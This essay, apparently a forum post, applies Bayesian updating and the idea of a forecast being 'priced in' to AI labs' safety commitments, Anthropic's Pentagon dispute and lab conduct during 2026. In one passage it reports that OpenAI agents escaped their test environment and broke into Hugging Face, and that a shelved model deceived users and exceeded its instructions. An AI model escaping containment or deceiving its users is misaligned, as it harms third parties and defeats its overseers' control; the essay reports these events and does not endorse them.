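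Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while still maintaining that no model had crossed a line that would require a pause. Withdrawing a promise early is better than breaking it without warning when it comes due, but in both cases people should be slower to trust the next one.

The implications of this failure for other promises also depend on its cause. If competition made the promise too burdensome to keep, then every lab is under similar pressure, and outsiders should trust burdensome promises less across the industry. If the main problem was bad design, as Karnofsky argued, then a lab might keep a promise with achievable goals. In that case, we should expect Anthropic to go on meeting the goals in its roadmap even when doing so begins to hurt the company. If competition was the cause, we should expect it to meet the goals that impose little burden and revise the rest.

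Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed in the same way about strategy, each taking the abandoned commitment as stronger evidence against the other's plan. Habryka thought that people should update "very substantially" against conditional commitments, in which a lab or government agrees now to slow down if AI later proves dangerous. He would have preferred to put the effort into measures that slow AI development directly, such as making companies liable for harm. Karnofsky answered that there had been too little political will for any kind of slowdown, and that this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause.

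### Scott Alexander's case against learning from dramatic events

In 2024 Scott Alexander argued that people should change their beliefs very little after a single dramatic event. His main example was whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Before the pandemic, someone might have thought it equally likely that laboratory leaks had a 33% chance or a 10% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade. That person's overall estimate would have been about 21% per decade.

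If Covid-19 proves to have been a lab leak, the more alarming theory becomes about 76% likely, and the chance of a lab-leak pandemic in the next decade rises to 27.5%. If it proves not to have been one, that chance falls to about 20%. Alexander argued that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably be alarmed at 20% too, so the origin of Covid-19 shouldn't decide the policy.

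He said the same of the attacks of 11 September 2001. People could have estimated from the record of smaller attacks that an enormous one would happen every fifty years or so, and decided in advance how much to spend on preventing it. They could then have kept to that plan when it happened. Instead, because the attack surprised them, they swung to the opposite extreme and saw terrorists everywhere.

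He thought his own movement had made this mistake twice. After FTX collapsed, effective altruists told each other to denounce suspicious executives early and to insist on strong boards. A year later, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back, the lessons became to accuse nobody without proof and to be wary of strong boards. He wrote that someone who updates as hard as possible on each disaster will go back and forth forever.

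Alexander allowed several exceptions. An event may reveal a flaw in the model behind a forecast. He imagined investigators discovering that a secret society, which used to manipulate financial markets, had recently switched to terrorism. The old rate of attacks would then be a poor guide to the future. People may also have thought the event almost impossible. And sometimes there is no long series of similar events to draw on, only a chance to learn how something works. He wrote that if your spouse is unfaithful at the first opportunity, you should think it much more likely to happen again.

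### On which side of Alexander's line does this case fall?

Alexander's argument holds for the catastrophe forecast. In the example above, the forecast moved from 40% to 40.4%, and anyone who thinks a 40.4% chance justifies drastic action should have thought the same at 40%. A reader who became much more frightened of AI on 24 February 2026 had probably not considered how competition might affect a voluntary promise.

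Beliefs about Anthropic are closer to the case of the spouse. Alexander's advice works best with a long record. There have been more than a hundred mass shootings in the United States, so one more hardly changes the share committed by any group. A lab makes few promises that are hard to keep, and outsiders see even fewer tested, so each result is a large part of the evidence.

The comparison with infidelity isn't exact, though. This was not Anthropic's first opportunity to break a commitment, since it had already carried out the ASL-3 measures, and it did not act in secret. Someone who also counts a lab's smaller promises and the tests it ran on time has a longer record to judge by and should update less.

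The exception for a changed pattern matters more than either of these points, because Anthropic has published the terms on which it will now delay, so a forecaster doesn't have to infer them from the company's character. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause if a dangerous model lacked the required safeguards. Under the current policy, it has to delay only if it also has a clear lead or careful rivals. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit. But anyone whose estimate of the chance of a pause relied on the old obligation should recalculate it from the new text, even if their opinion of the company hasn't changed.

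Not every later revision weakened the policy. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By July it had issued four further versions, according to the list in the latest one. A forecaster who counted only the February change would be making the mistake Alexander described and treating the most dramatic revision as the whole record.

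### When the critics expected it

Alexander's argument can be misused to dismiss people who turn out to be right, on the grounds that they would have seen confirmation in anything. After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists discussed how to treat critics whose existing beliefs fit the disaster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that only the likelihood ratio matters. If the collapse was more likely on the critics' view than on the alternative, everyone should move towards that view, whether or not the critics expected the collapse.

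In the example of hollow and binding commitments, a lab has a 95% chance of dropping an expensive promise if its commitments are hollow and a 50% chance if they are binding, a ratio of 1.9. People who accept both figures still update by different amounts, depending on their starting beliefs. A critic who was 95% sure that the commitments were hollow rises to 97%, someone who was evenly divided rises to 66%, and a supporter who put it at 20% rises to 32%. The critic can reasonably say that the event was priced in, but the supporter can't, because they thought the commitments were probably binding.

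An abandoned commitment supports only the claims that made it more likely, and Anthropic's critics made several claims. One was that competition would weaken any burdensome promise. Another, closer to Bensinger's, was that the people in charge are prone to excuse dishonesty. The change of policy is much better evidence for the first. Suppose that unscrupulous leaders had a 95% chance of dropping the promise, and that honest leaders who had come to think it harmful, with the same rivals and the same unhelpful government, had an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so someone who had put the probability of unscrupulous leadership at 20% should raise it to 23%.

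To go further than that, a person needs evidence about how the company behaved, and that evidence is mixed. Unscrupulous leaders would have been more likely to keep the promise on paper until the last moment, so the early, public announcement counts in Anthropic's favour. The assurances Habryka describes count against it, especially if the people who gave them knew the promise could be withdrawn. Thomas's admission supports Habryka's account of what employees said, but an unscrupulous company would discourage that kind of admission. Bensinger's change of mind would be too large if it rested on this event alone, but he was responding to what he had seen at AI labs, including OpenAI, over a longer period.

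### Belief and coordination

Alexander thought dramatic events matter much more for coordination than for belief. When newspapers reported in 2017 that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had abused women, few people in Hollywood learned anything new about how common abuse was, but everyone now knew that everyone else knew. People who had kept quiet because they expected to stand alone could see that others would join them, and the #MeToo movement followed.

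A public retreat from a safety promise can also show people what others know. Someone whose trust in the next promise falls from 14% to 10% has learned little about Anthropic, but now knows that regulators, journalists and rival labs have read the same announcement. Habryka treated the retreat as an occasion for people in AI safety to jointly reconsider their work. He estimated that about 60% of the field's people and money had gone into plans built around conditional commitments, though Karnofsky and others thought this was too high. Karnofsky hoped regulators might conclude from the change that they could not leave safety to the companies, which he believed himself.

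Coordination can also get worse. Mowshowitz expected the change to make other labs less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those that wanted to press ahead regardless. One commenter compared the old promise to nuclear deterrence. A country may gain nothing by retaliating after an attack, but it threatens to do so to deter one. Similarly, the promise to pause was supposed to influence rivals before pausing alone became pointless. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible promise would have prevented the race, but thought one could learn little about whether it could have worked from its failure once nobody believed in it.

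These effects can move a catastrophe forecast even when the event itself is weak evidence and the forecaster's opinion of Anthropic's honesty stays the same. The forecast should fall if the forecaster thinks the announcement has made strict regulation more likely, and rise if they think it has mainly made it more acceptable for other labs to drop their own promises.

Karnofsky complained that people had come to treat such policies as sacred, so that any loosening looked dishonourable. Mowshowitz replied that only the prospect of angry reactions had ever enforced the commitments. If he is right, people who don't object because they saw the change coming may have forecast it correctly, but they also make the next promise easier to break.

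## When is "already priced in" a sound answer, and when is it an excuse?

In the comment that called the weaker policy "priced in", McInnis also wrote that it had been completely obvious from day one that incentives would push Anthropic this way. That may well be true. But someone who had never thought about the policy could have written the same words that day, and so could someone who had trusted it and forgotten. Four questions help to tell these people apart:

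1. Did they state the expectation beforehand, with a probability?
2. Does their overall forecast contain it?
3. Did they expect the degree that they have now seen, or only the direction?
4. Can they name something that would have lowered their forecast, and by how much?

### Putting a prediction on record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post, describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and takes credit every time the market falls. According to the post, forecasters can claim a good record only if they publish their predictions beforehand, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

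The post was aimed at Yudkowsky, who had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for updating slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" but published no comparable forecasts himself. He had said he avoided putting numbers on his intuitions about dates because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. The post argued that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and can't find out whether their intuitions are any good without testing them.

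A similar argument broke out in 2026 over Yudkowsky's claim that he had never trusted Anthropic's policy and had been right to call it empty. A LessWrong commenter, with some help from an AI research tool, searched Yudkowsky's book and posts and his research institute's publications for the place where he had called it that, but found no such prediction. The closest passages argued that tests and company policies would not be enough to make AI safe. The commenter pointed out that something can be insufficient without being empty. A vegan diet, for example, won't end animal suffering, but it still does something.

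Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made several predictions of this kind in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a 2024 gathering for readers and writers of LessWrong. More than 30 people were in the room, and Habryka thought a loud, clear prediction in front of them was about as good a record as one usually gets. The commenter objected that this was hearsay, given two years later by a witness with a conflict of interest. Nobody had shown exactly what Yudkowsky said, how confident he was or what else he predicted at the time.

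They agreed on a good deal. The commenter accepted Yudkowsky's word that he had never trusted the policy, since people never write down most of what they believe. But Yudkowsky was also asking strangers to trust his forecasts more, and the commenter wanted a written prediction or several witnesses for that. The people who had been in the room should update on what they heard. Habryka agreed that his own testimony alone wasn't much evidence, but thought that the memories of two or three others would add up to quite a lot.

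Yudkowsky left a much better record in a dispute with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about how AI would progress. Both wrote down a probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability, so a reader who had trusted both men's views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. Christiano had expected the bet to be mostly noise, and a likelihood ratio of two is weak evidence. But anyone can calculate it from the written forecasts, which isn't possible for the conversation at LessOnline.

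Some predictions are public but too vague to score. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small project could suddenly build an AI powerful enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky later said that events had fit his view better than Hanson's. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth about how soon AI would matter, but thought a takeover by a tiny team looked even less likely now that leading projects cost billions of dollars. Habryka answered that teams of about ten people often outperform huge ones. More than a decade after the debate, well-informed readers still disagreed about who had won.

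Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has a better claim than Yudkowsky to have warned people about the company's promises. On 29 November 2025, three months before the policy changed, he published a post arguing that the company was untrustworthy. He listed commitments it had already weakened, including one to plan its finances around a possible pause, which he said it had removed without announcement. He asked employees whether they really believed the company's leaders would keep their promises if that meant falling behind in the race. The commenter who had searched for Yudkowsky's prediction said that Samin had very good standing to say "I told you so".

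Even so, Samin's post would be hard to score. It contains no probabilities, and he phrased his most relevant expectations as questions. One was whether Anthropic's leaders would draw attention to the promises they dropped. If he meant that they wouldn't, he was wrong about the biggest case, because Anthropic announced the February change on its website and explained its reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also complained that "untrustworthy" was too vague, since Samin hadn't said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI labs, companies in general or some other standard.

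In his post, Samin also made an argument close to conservation of expected evidence. He wrote that if Anthropic's leaders were honestly learning, their changes of mind should look like a random walk, but that they kept moving towards less responsibility. This is some evidence against them, but not proof, because honest people can also drift one way for a while, like the person in the boat who grows more worried as the reassuring sign fails to appear.

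Anyone who judges a forecaster by a few remembered predictions also needs to know who picked them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) criticised Yudkowsky's record using examples from his past. Its author later explained how the examples were found, because this affects how representative they are and how much anyone should update on them. The author had come across them while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and this reading had lowered the author's opinion of Yudkowsky's record. Admirers who collect his successes should also explain how they found them.

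### Checking that the forecast contains the expectation

People can predict an event in writing and still leave it out of their overall forecast. Carlsmith found this mistake in his own 5% forecast of catastrophe by imagining that highly capable AI systems had arrived. His figures implied that his forecast would then be about 8%, but he expected to be far more scared than that.

In his essay's example, you think a future model is 80% likely to be "scary smart". You put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your forecast today should be 42%. If the model turns out to be scary smart, your forecast rises eight points to 50%, and you can fairly say you had mostly priced it in.

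But suppose someone had asked you for a single figure while the model was still years away, and you had said 10% because nothing around you felt dangerous. If you jump to 50% when you meet a scary-smart model, your forecast had never included such models, even if you had been predicting them in every conversation.

Dividing the forecast into cases doesn't help if you underestimate how each case will look from close up. From a distance, you might put catastrophe at 20% if the model is scary smart, which gives 18% overall. Carlsmith showed how this could cost you money. You expect that a ticket paying $100 in the event of a catastrophe would be worth $20 to you in that case, so you promise to sell one for $30 if the model turns out scary smart. It does, you now think that the ticket is worth $50, and you still have to sell it for $30. (He ignored the difficulty of collecting the winnings.)

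The forecaster at 37% can run the same check by imagining that the race has become undeniable. If they would then say 40%, their figures are consistent. If they would say 60%, their overall forecast should already have been 55%, and the race was not priced in even though they gave it a 90% chance.

An imagined reaction isn't always a good guide. Carlsmith gave the example of people with a fear of flying, who know they will overestimate the danger once they are on the plane, and so shouldn't adopt that estimate while still at home. He trusted his future self about AI because his future self would have seen much more, but he thought he must trust him just as much if he turned out to be less afraid.

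Yudkowsky had a different complaint about the 5%. He called it an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them until the result is tiny. Carlsmith's check can reveal this error too. You imagine that the early steps have already happened and ask directly how worried you would be, instead of multiplying all the probabilities.

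### Expecting the right amount

Someone who had adopted the *AI 2027* scenario's revenue figures could fairly say that OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 was priced in, since it was only 11% higher than they expected. By September 2026, the largest AI company's revenue was 71% higher than they expected, so that result was not priced in, even though they had again correctly predicted growth.

The second version of Anthropic's policy is a similar case. Some readers may have expected the company to use the clause that let it lower its safeguards after a less careful rival had reached a dangerous level. But as Mowshowitz pointed out, the company is now willing to reach such a level first. Those readers had priced in a smaller retreat than the one Anthropic made.

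Predicting only the direction of a change can also be too easy. In April 2022, after the Metaculus forecast for an early form of general AI had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky publicly asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. Within a month, it had moved about another five years closer. He claimed this as a successful prediction, though an indirect one, and admitted that he had again understated how far things would move.

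A commenter answered with two predictions about the forecast date on a similar Metaculus question. The commenter gave an 80% chance that the date would move at least five years closer at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years further away at some point in the same period. Both predictions soon came true. The date went from June 2036 to July 2043 in about two months, and later came back to March 2038. When a forecast swings that much, someone deserves almost no credit for predicting only that it will move in a certain direction at some point.

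The Metaculus forecast's second jump in 2022 followed the release of Gato, a DeepMind system that could both use language and play video games. One forecaster had already thought such abilities were within reach, but doubted that anyone would bother to combine them in one system, as the Metaculus question required. Gato removed that doubt, and the forecaster's date moved from 2034 to 2026. The forecaster was right to update, having priced in the abilities but not their combination.

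### What would have lowered the forecast?

In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone who was worried about AI say that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". The remark was offhand, but Carlsmith pointed out that evidence doesn't work that way. Like von Spee's judges, the speaker let observations count in only one direction, since observations could make them more worried but only abstract reasoning could make them less so.

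Someone who says that a lab's reckless behaviour would confirm their fears should become a little less afraid whenever a lab has the chance to behave recklessly and doesn't. The forecaster who gives a race a 90% chance and expects it to add three points to their estimate of the danger must lower that estimate by 27 points if there is no race. Suppose they say instead that a year of obvious restraint would lower it only from 37% to 35%. A race could then have raised it by only about 0.2 points. They can't call racing a major cause of the danger if its absence would hardly reassure them.

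Mowshowitz partly passes this test. He said beforehand that a long and costly pause by Anthropic would prove him wrong, but not how much it would change his view. Samin asked Anthropic's employees to write down what evidence would make them leave the company, and critics could likewise write down what would make them trust it more.

Yudkowsky told people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to call him wrong whenever a company makes a promise or shows an arguable sign of hope. This is sensible up to a point, since promises are easy to make. But a lab that is keeping an open-ended promise could still break it tomorrow, so anyone who counts only final results will record broken promises as they happen and may never record a kept one.

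A deadline solves this problem. For example, a forecaster could write that their forecast will fall by five points if any frontier lab delays a finished model by six months for safety reasons before the end of next year. Yudkowsky has recognised costly good conduct before. His one exception to the rule that AI companies break expensive promises was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. In 2026 labs did hold back in some ways, so anyone who had named such acts in advance could check themselves against what they wrote.

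### Taking credit without taking a risk

Carlsmith also described worriers who say their view makes no confident predictions until the moment everyone drops dead, yet claim credit after the fact for any events that seem to fit it.

Suppose that a race was 95% likely if the pessimists' view of the AI industry was right, and 60% likely if the optimists' view was right. A reader who thought the two views equally likely should raise their confidence in the pessimists' view by 11 points, to 61%, once the labs race. If the labs had not raced, the reader should have lowered it by 39 points, to 11%.

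Now suppose a pessimist would have dismissed a year without a race by saying the labs were only waiting for a better moment. They would have treated neither result as a test of their view, so they can't claim the 11 points. They may still say the race didn't surprise them, but that gives nobody else a reason to trust their other forecasts.

### Saving face

"Priced in" can also be an excuse for keeping a forecast that was too low. Suppose someone gave a race a 90% chance but catastrophe only 15%. The labs race, and 40% now seems right to them. The race alone could have raised their forecast to 16.7% at most. If they say the race was priced in and stay near 15%, they will look consistent but report a number they no longer believe.

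The earlier estimate was probably a mistake, and even a fully expected event can reveal such a mistake. A commenter on LessWrong compared this to a false proof that everyone accepts until someone finds a counterexample years later. Mathematicians then recheck the proof and find an error that any of them could have found on the first day. Similarly, a race someone expected can prompt them to check their reasoning and notice that they had never properly thought through its consequences. Carlsmith suspected that embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more to stop people from admitting such errors than any wish to be consistent.

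But the new number may be wrong too. Carlsmith reported that on some days he couldn't see how AI could go well, while on others the argument for catastrophe sounded suspiciously specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part is most prominent that day. Someone who jumps from 15% to 40% on the morning of a dramatic headline should therefore estimate again a week later before deciding which figure was wrong.

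### Reacting to the same expectation again

Some people make the opposite mistake and update on news they had already accounted for. Carlsmith did this in April 2023, when researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated village and held a Valentine's Day party. The paper made it feel more likely to him that our own world is a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it. He would have given a very high probability to seeing a paper like this, so it should hardly have changed his view.

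He called this an avoidable mistake. The news had made an abstract belief vivid, and he took the vividness for evidence. A forecaster can make the same mistake with every new story about competition between labs. If the forecaster at 37% reads five reports about the start of one race and treats each as a separate event, they will reach 52.5% instead of 40%.

Someone who suspects they are doing this can ask how likely they would have considered the headline the day before it appeared. If they would have called it almost certain, they should update very little, even if the headline is frightening.

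### Expectations that nobody else heard

In the 2026 discussion of Anthropic's policy, another reader wrote that people had told the company its danger thresholds were too ambiguous, and that it had brushed them off. Someone asked for evidence that anyone had said so at the time. The reader answered, "It's something I thought in my head", and was sure somebody must have said it publicly.

A thought like that can't persuade other people, but it could still be a good reason for the reader not to update. Conservation of expected evidence applies to a person's own probabilities, whether or not they shared them. Someone who privately gave a race a 90% chance learns as much from seeing it as someone who published the figure.

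People remember their own expectations badly. In hindsight bias, for example, people who know how something turned out greatly overestimate how predictable it was. A person who remembers having been 90% sure of a race may have been only 60% sure. Then their forecast of catastrophe would have been 28%, and the race should have raised it by 12 points instead of three.

They can work out what their forecast should be now without knowing what they used to think. Once the race is certain, their forecast should equal their probability of catastrophe given a race, which is 40% in this example. They can leave the forecast alone if it is already 40%, but if it is 28% they should raise it to 40%, even if they clearly remember expecting the race.

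Hindsight can distort that 40% as well, because people may change their minds about how dangerous a race is after watching one begin. A dated private note of both figures would guard against this, but it would do little to convince strangers, who can't tell how many other notes the person wrote and threw away.

The old probability still matters for judging how well someone forecasts. A person who wrongly believes they foresaw the last five events will be too confident about the sixth. This is a reason to write predictions down, even for someone who doesn't care about impressing anyone.

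### What an honest statement would contain

An honest claim that something was priced in would give the probability that the person had assigned to the event, and when they recorded it. It would include their forecast of catastrophe with and without the event, and separate what they had expected from what they had not. It would also give the new forecast, even if the change was small. The forecaster from the earlier examples might write this after a lab has dropped an important safety commitment:

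> In January I gave a 90% chance that the labs would race. I put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if they did and 10% if they didn't, which made 37% overall. They are racing, so I moved to 40%. If they had clearly held back, I would have moved to 10%. I thought a mild race was twice as likely as a severe one, with a 30% chance of catastrophe in a mild race and 60% in a severe one. I also gave a 53% chance that, if the labs raced, at least one would drop an important safety commitment this year. One now has. I think this was twice as likely in a severe race, so I have moved again, to 45%. If no lab had done so by the end of the year, I would have moved down to 34%. I had already priced in most of the news about the race, but only about half of the news about the commitment.

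With figures like these, a critic can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks labs drop commitments just as often in mild races would tell the forecaster to go back to 40%. Someone else might think 40% was far too high. The forecaster could pass all four tests and still be wrong about the 40%, because the tests only check whether a forecast already includes an event.

Few people would write two paragraphs in reply to a headline, but they could comment, "I gave the race 90%, so I'm up three points." Another reader could still ask what would have lowered that estimate.

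## What should the same forecaster do when labs hold back?

The forecaster who gave a race a 90% chance raised their estimate by three points when it began and would have lowered it by 27 if it hadn't. Anyone who barely updates on each new sign of racing must therefore be ready to make a large update when a lab does something they didn't expect.

By late 2026 the labs were clearly racing, but one could still hold back. After a lab dropped an important commitment, the forecaster thought mild and severe races equally likely and put catastrophe at 45%. Suppose they also put the chance that some lab will delay a finished model by six months for safety reasons at 30% in a mild race and 10% in a severe one, which makes it 20% overall. A delay would then lower the catastrophe forecast by 7.5 points, to 37.5%, while no delay would raise it by only 1.9 points.

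### Ruthenis's model of the labs

In early 2026, Ruthenis set out a cynical model of the labs that he had held for years, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running page of notes on LessWrong. He described safety at frontier labs as "a bunch of shallow instincts" covering an entity that ultimately maximises its own power. In his model, employees and perhaps even leaders sincerely believe they are acting responsibly, and the lab funds a good deal of safety work as long as it takes only a small share of the budget. But when safety seriously conflicts with the lab's power or progress, the lab bends or discards it "every time", and people inside find reasons why that was the responsible choice. One of his examples was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI and never received the computing power the company had promised.

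Much of what people cite in the labs' favour is not evidence against this model. Ruthenis expected sincere employees, published safety research and statements in support of regulation, because they require little sacrifice from a lab. He asked readers whether any lab had made a meaningful sacrifice for safety in the past four years. The only case he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was still going on, and he said he had updated on it "somewhat".

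Ruthenis expected Anthropic's stand to fail, and put most of his probability on four outcomes: Anthropic would give in at once, the government would force it to comply, it would seem to win and then quietly yield over time, or it would refuse and the government would destroy it. He would have counted the last outcome as support for his model too, because a lab that doesn't put power first would then have stopped being a frontier lab.

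He also named two outcomes that would meaningfully improve his view of the company. In one, Anthropic kept both the partnership and its terms, and didn't give in later. He admitted that outsiders might be unable to tell whether it had given in secretly. In the other, Anthropic lost the partnership "at great cost" but survived and remained a frontier lab. Few critics of the labs have said so clearly what would change their minds, though he gave no probabilities and didn't say what would count as a great cost.

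### The dispute with the Pentagon

According to *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and the Pentagon at first had to follow the same usage policy as other customers. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon refused and threatened consequences.

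Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. It had dropped its promise to pause that same week, so it kept one commitment under immediate threat within days of giving up another about the future.

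President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that the government normally reserves that designation for foreign adversaries. The decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge blocked one of the two designations, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit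 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

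Most of Ruthenis's second outcome has therefore happened. Anthropic has lost the partnership, unless the courts restore it, and is still one of the leading labs. It is less clear that the loss hurt Anthropic badly. *AI #156 Part 1* reported in February that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and the contract was worth less than 1% of the money raised. In April the company could still work for other agencies, and military contractors could use its models outside their Pentagon work, according to the news site MeriTalk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government was looking for a way to adopt Anthropic's powerful Mythos model while it defended the ban. But the Washington court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg's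 *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The forecaster should also judge Anthropic's refusal by the loss it risked rather than the loss it ended up with, because it had to decide before it knew what refusing would cost. Suppose its leaders saw a 10% chance that refusing would destroy a tenth of the company's value. The expected loss would then have been $3.8 billion, or nineteen times the value of the contract. A lab that takes such a risk shows the same willingness to lose money whether it ends up losing little or is ruined.

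By mid-September, shortly before the appeals ruling, Ruthenis had not edited his post but had added a long note arguing that current AI methods probably can't produce an AI that transforms everything. The note wasn't about how the labs behave. He had also said in the original post that the labs' character made little difference in the end, because they would either fail to control a superhuman AI or never build one. Someone with his views could therefore come to think much better of Anthropic without changing their catastrophe forecast.

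### How much should the refusal have moved a cynic?

Suppose a forecaster began 2026 with 80% confidence in Ruthenis's cynical model and 20% in a more optimistic one, in which labs sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. They gave Anthropic a 10% chance of refusing the Pentagon under the cynical model and 60% under the optimistic one, or 20% overall. Once Anthropic refused, their confidence in the cynical model should have fallen to 40%. If Anthropic had given in, that confidence should have risen to 90%.

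A commenter under Ruthenis's post read the refusal more cynically. If Anthropic gave in, the government would learn that it could make a lab shape its models however officials liked, so a lab that wanted power would have its own reason to resist. Someone who accepts this might raise the chance of a refusal on the cynical model from 10% to 40%, and their confidence in that model then falls only to 73%. But they must also accept that a surrender would have raised their confidence only to 86%, instead of 90%. Ruthenis can't switch to this reading, because he wrote at the time that he expected the stand to fail.

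A court later released emails between Amodei and a Pentagon official, Emil Michael. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), they show that the two were fighting over safeguards rather than access. If Anthropic took the same position in private as in public, it was probably not staging the dispute for publicity. The emails are weaker evidence that Anthropic wasn't seeking power, since deciding how the military may use a model is a form of power.

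The dispute is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would ever slow down. It lost business to protect two limits on how a customer could use its models, and neither limit kept it from training the next one.

### What the labs and their staff did later in 2026

Another commenter under Ruthenis's post, who was more hopeful about safety work inside labs, argued that labs care more about time than resources. The people building new models would grumble a little about losing 5% of their computing power to safety research, but they really hate safety reviews that delay a release. The commenter saw this as room for a good bargain. Someone else replied that safety work which never delays anything just makes a company look responsible. If both are right about what labs value, then accepting delays is the best test of whether a lab will give up something it values for safety.

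Most of what happened from July onwards involved no delay. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Ruthenis's model already includes many well-meaning employees, so the letter is weak evidence against it. One sceptic on LessWrong remarked that lab leaders can easily sign a reassuring petition if it is worded loosely enough not to contradict their visible actions.

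In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, answered that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

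In November, Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. This partly answers a complaint the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made in a June post, quoted in Willison (2026). Howard, who didn't want a slowdown himself, said that a leading lab that really wanted to slow down AI that improves itself would stop using its own best model for frontier research, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. Amodei's proposed wait would set the leading lab back most, but only if it became law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

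Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Both decisions delayed OpenAI's work, but a lab with no interest in safety might have made them too. A company whose software has just attacked another firm has legal reasons to stop, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If its researchers kept using the shelved model internally, shelving it lost OpenAI some sales but slowed its development very little.

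Labs also let in outside evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Shortly before both announcements, the sceptic who had doubted the petition published a list of acts that would count as signs of good faith, each with a probability. They gave only a 10% chance that any leading lab would, within a year, give up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish. It is debatable whether Anthropic's terms meet that standard, because it can still require redactions. If they do, the sceptic should change their view considerably, and anyone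 can check this because the list was public.

The table gives one set of guesses for the forecaster who began the year 80% sure of the cynical model. The last column shows how sure of it they would be after each act if that act were the only news.

| Act | Chance on the cynical model | Chance on the kinder model | Confidence in the cynical model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | 70% | 90% | 76% |
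| OpenAI's partial pause | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Leaders' calls for a slowdown | 50% | 75% | 73% |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 45% | 70% | 72% |
| Evaluators inside labs | 35% | 70% | 67% |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | 10% | 60% | 40% |

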